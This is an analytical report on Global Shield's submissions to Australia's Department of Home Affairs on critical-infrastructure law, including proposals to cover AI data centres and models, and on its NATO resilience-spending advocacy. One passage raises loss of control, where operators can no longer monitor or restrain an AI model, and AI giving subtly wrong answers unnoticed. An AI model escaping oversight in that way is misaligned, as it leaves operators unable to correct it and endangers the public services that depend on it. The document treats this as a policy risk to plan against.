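Global Shield Australia has focused on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which requires owners of assets such as power grids and ports to manage the risks to them. Between August 2025 and May 2026, it sent the Department of Home Affairs at least five submissions on the Act or the related cyber strategy. Two of them, *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Proposed Enhancements* (2026) and *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on the Exposure Draft* (2026), deal with the rules for companies' risk management programmes.

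In its most ambitious submission, from December 2025, Global Shield Australia argues that each company assesses its own assets, but only the national government can see how a failure in one sector would spread to others. The submission's draft section 60A would require an assessment of all hazards to critical infrastructure at least every three years, with a version for parliament. The model is Britain's public risk register, which compares 89 risks by likelihood and impact. This is the most practical form of the all-hazards idea, since a map of which hospitals depend on which power stations is useful regardless of what causes an outage.

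Three of the submission's eight recommendations concern AI. Under the current Act, a data centre counts as critical only if it wholly or primarily serves government or other critical infrastructure and handles their "business critical data". A centre in Sydney could train a model that later helps run the electricity grid, hospitals and fraud detection, yet still fall outside the law because it mainly serves the AI developer during training and the general public afterwards. Global Shield Australia proposes extending the Act to any centre that trains or runs the most advanced general-purpose models, perhaps above a threshold of size or computing power.

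It proposes later extending the Act to the models themselves. It describes four stages of dependence on AI, from an optional tool to something as essential as electricity. In late 2025 it placed Australia between the second and third stages, where a major failure would cause disruption lasting days. Faulty software usually crashes visibly, but an AI system can give slightly wrong answers for hours or days before anyone notices. Many services may also rely on the same few models, so one fault could spread widely. Owners would also have to plan for loss of control, where operators can no longer predict, monitor or restrain a model.

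The case for covering data centres is strong because doing so would close an existing gap in the law. Covering models is harder because most leading developers are overseas, and an Australian regulator has much less power over a company in California than over a building in Sydney. The submission leaves the definitions, thresholds and duties to later consultation, and the companies and the government are most likely to disagree on these.

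Global Shield Australia has also asked the government to prepare to use its "last resort" powers. In a grave emergency, the minister can demand information from companies, give them orders and call in the national signals intelligence agency. Reforms in 2024 extended some of these powers from cyberattacks to all hazards. The organisation wants clear guidance on when ministers would use these powers, and regular exercises to test them.

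Global Shield Australia went further in its *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Proposed Amendments* (2026), backing changes that would make it easier to use a separate power to give companies orders before an emergency. The minister would no longer need a formal adverse assessment from the domestic security service, only its tailored advice. Global Shield Australia would also let ministers use the power against dangers with no hostile actor behind them, such as solar storms or failing AI systems. These changes follow from all-hazards thinking, but the requirement for an adverse assessment restrains ministers as well as slowing them down. Global Shield Australia accepts that a wider power over private companies needs careful thought, and relies mainly on published guidance to reassure them.

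The May 2026 submission also contains the best evidence of access in either country. In it, Global Shield Australia says it belongs to the department's Resilience Expert Advisory Group. This is probably accurate, since the submission was addressed to the same department. The government's proposals matched one of Global Shield Australia's earlier requests, for fewer procedural and legal obstacles to the minister's powers. It was still asking for the other two, guidance and regular testing. It is hard to tell whether the organisation influenced the government or the two simply agreed, because water companies asked for clearer rules on these powers as early as 2020, and banks did so in 2025.

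### NATO and the meaning of resilience

By 2026 Global Shield was working beyond the two countries named in its early funding. A profile of Jobe Solomon by RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes Solomon as Global Shield's director of NATO policy and a former Pentagon official with more than 20 years in security and crisis response. Solomon's work concerns Article 3 of the NATO treaty, under which members must maintain their own capacity to resist attack. NATO now interprets this to include energy supplies, civil defence and the continuity of government.

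The opportunity came from NATO members' agreement at The Hague in 2025 to spend 5% of GDP on security by 2035, including up to 1.5% on infrastructure, civil preparedness and similar purposes. In RUSI's *From Tehran to Brussels*, written before the July 2026 summit in Ankara, Solomon warned that members had little guidance on what counts. Some had counted military pensions and border security towards an earlier pledge to spend 2% on defence.

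Sweden's case shows how much the target depends on what counts as resilience spending. Sweden has given Ukraine over 100 billion kronor in military aid and was considering counting such aid towards the 1.5%. Swedish GDP is roughly 6.5 trillion kronor, so the aid given so far is about equal to one year of the resilience target. If it all counted, Sweden could meet the target for a year without strengthening any bridges or power lines at home. Solomon nonetheless considers Sweden one of the alliance's best examples of civil defence.

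Solomon proposed public rules on what qualifies, a protected share of existing innovation funds for resilience projects, and spending targets tied to NATO's seven baseline requirements for resilience, modelled on its existing targets for military forces. The public rules would cost almost nothing and would make the other two measures easier to enforce. The argument mentions AI only briefly, as one of the technologies that make it easier for non-state groups to cause catastrophic harm. RUSI published the piece as Solomon's personal view, so it is good evidence of what Global Shield's NATO director wanted but not a formal statement of the organisation's policy.
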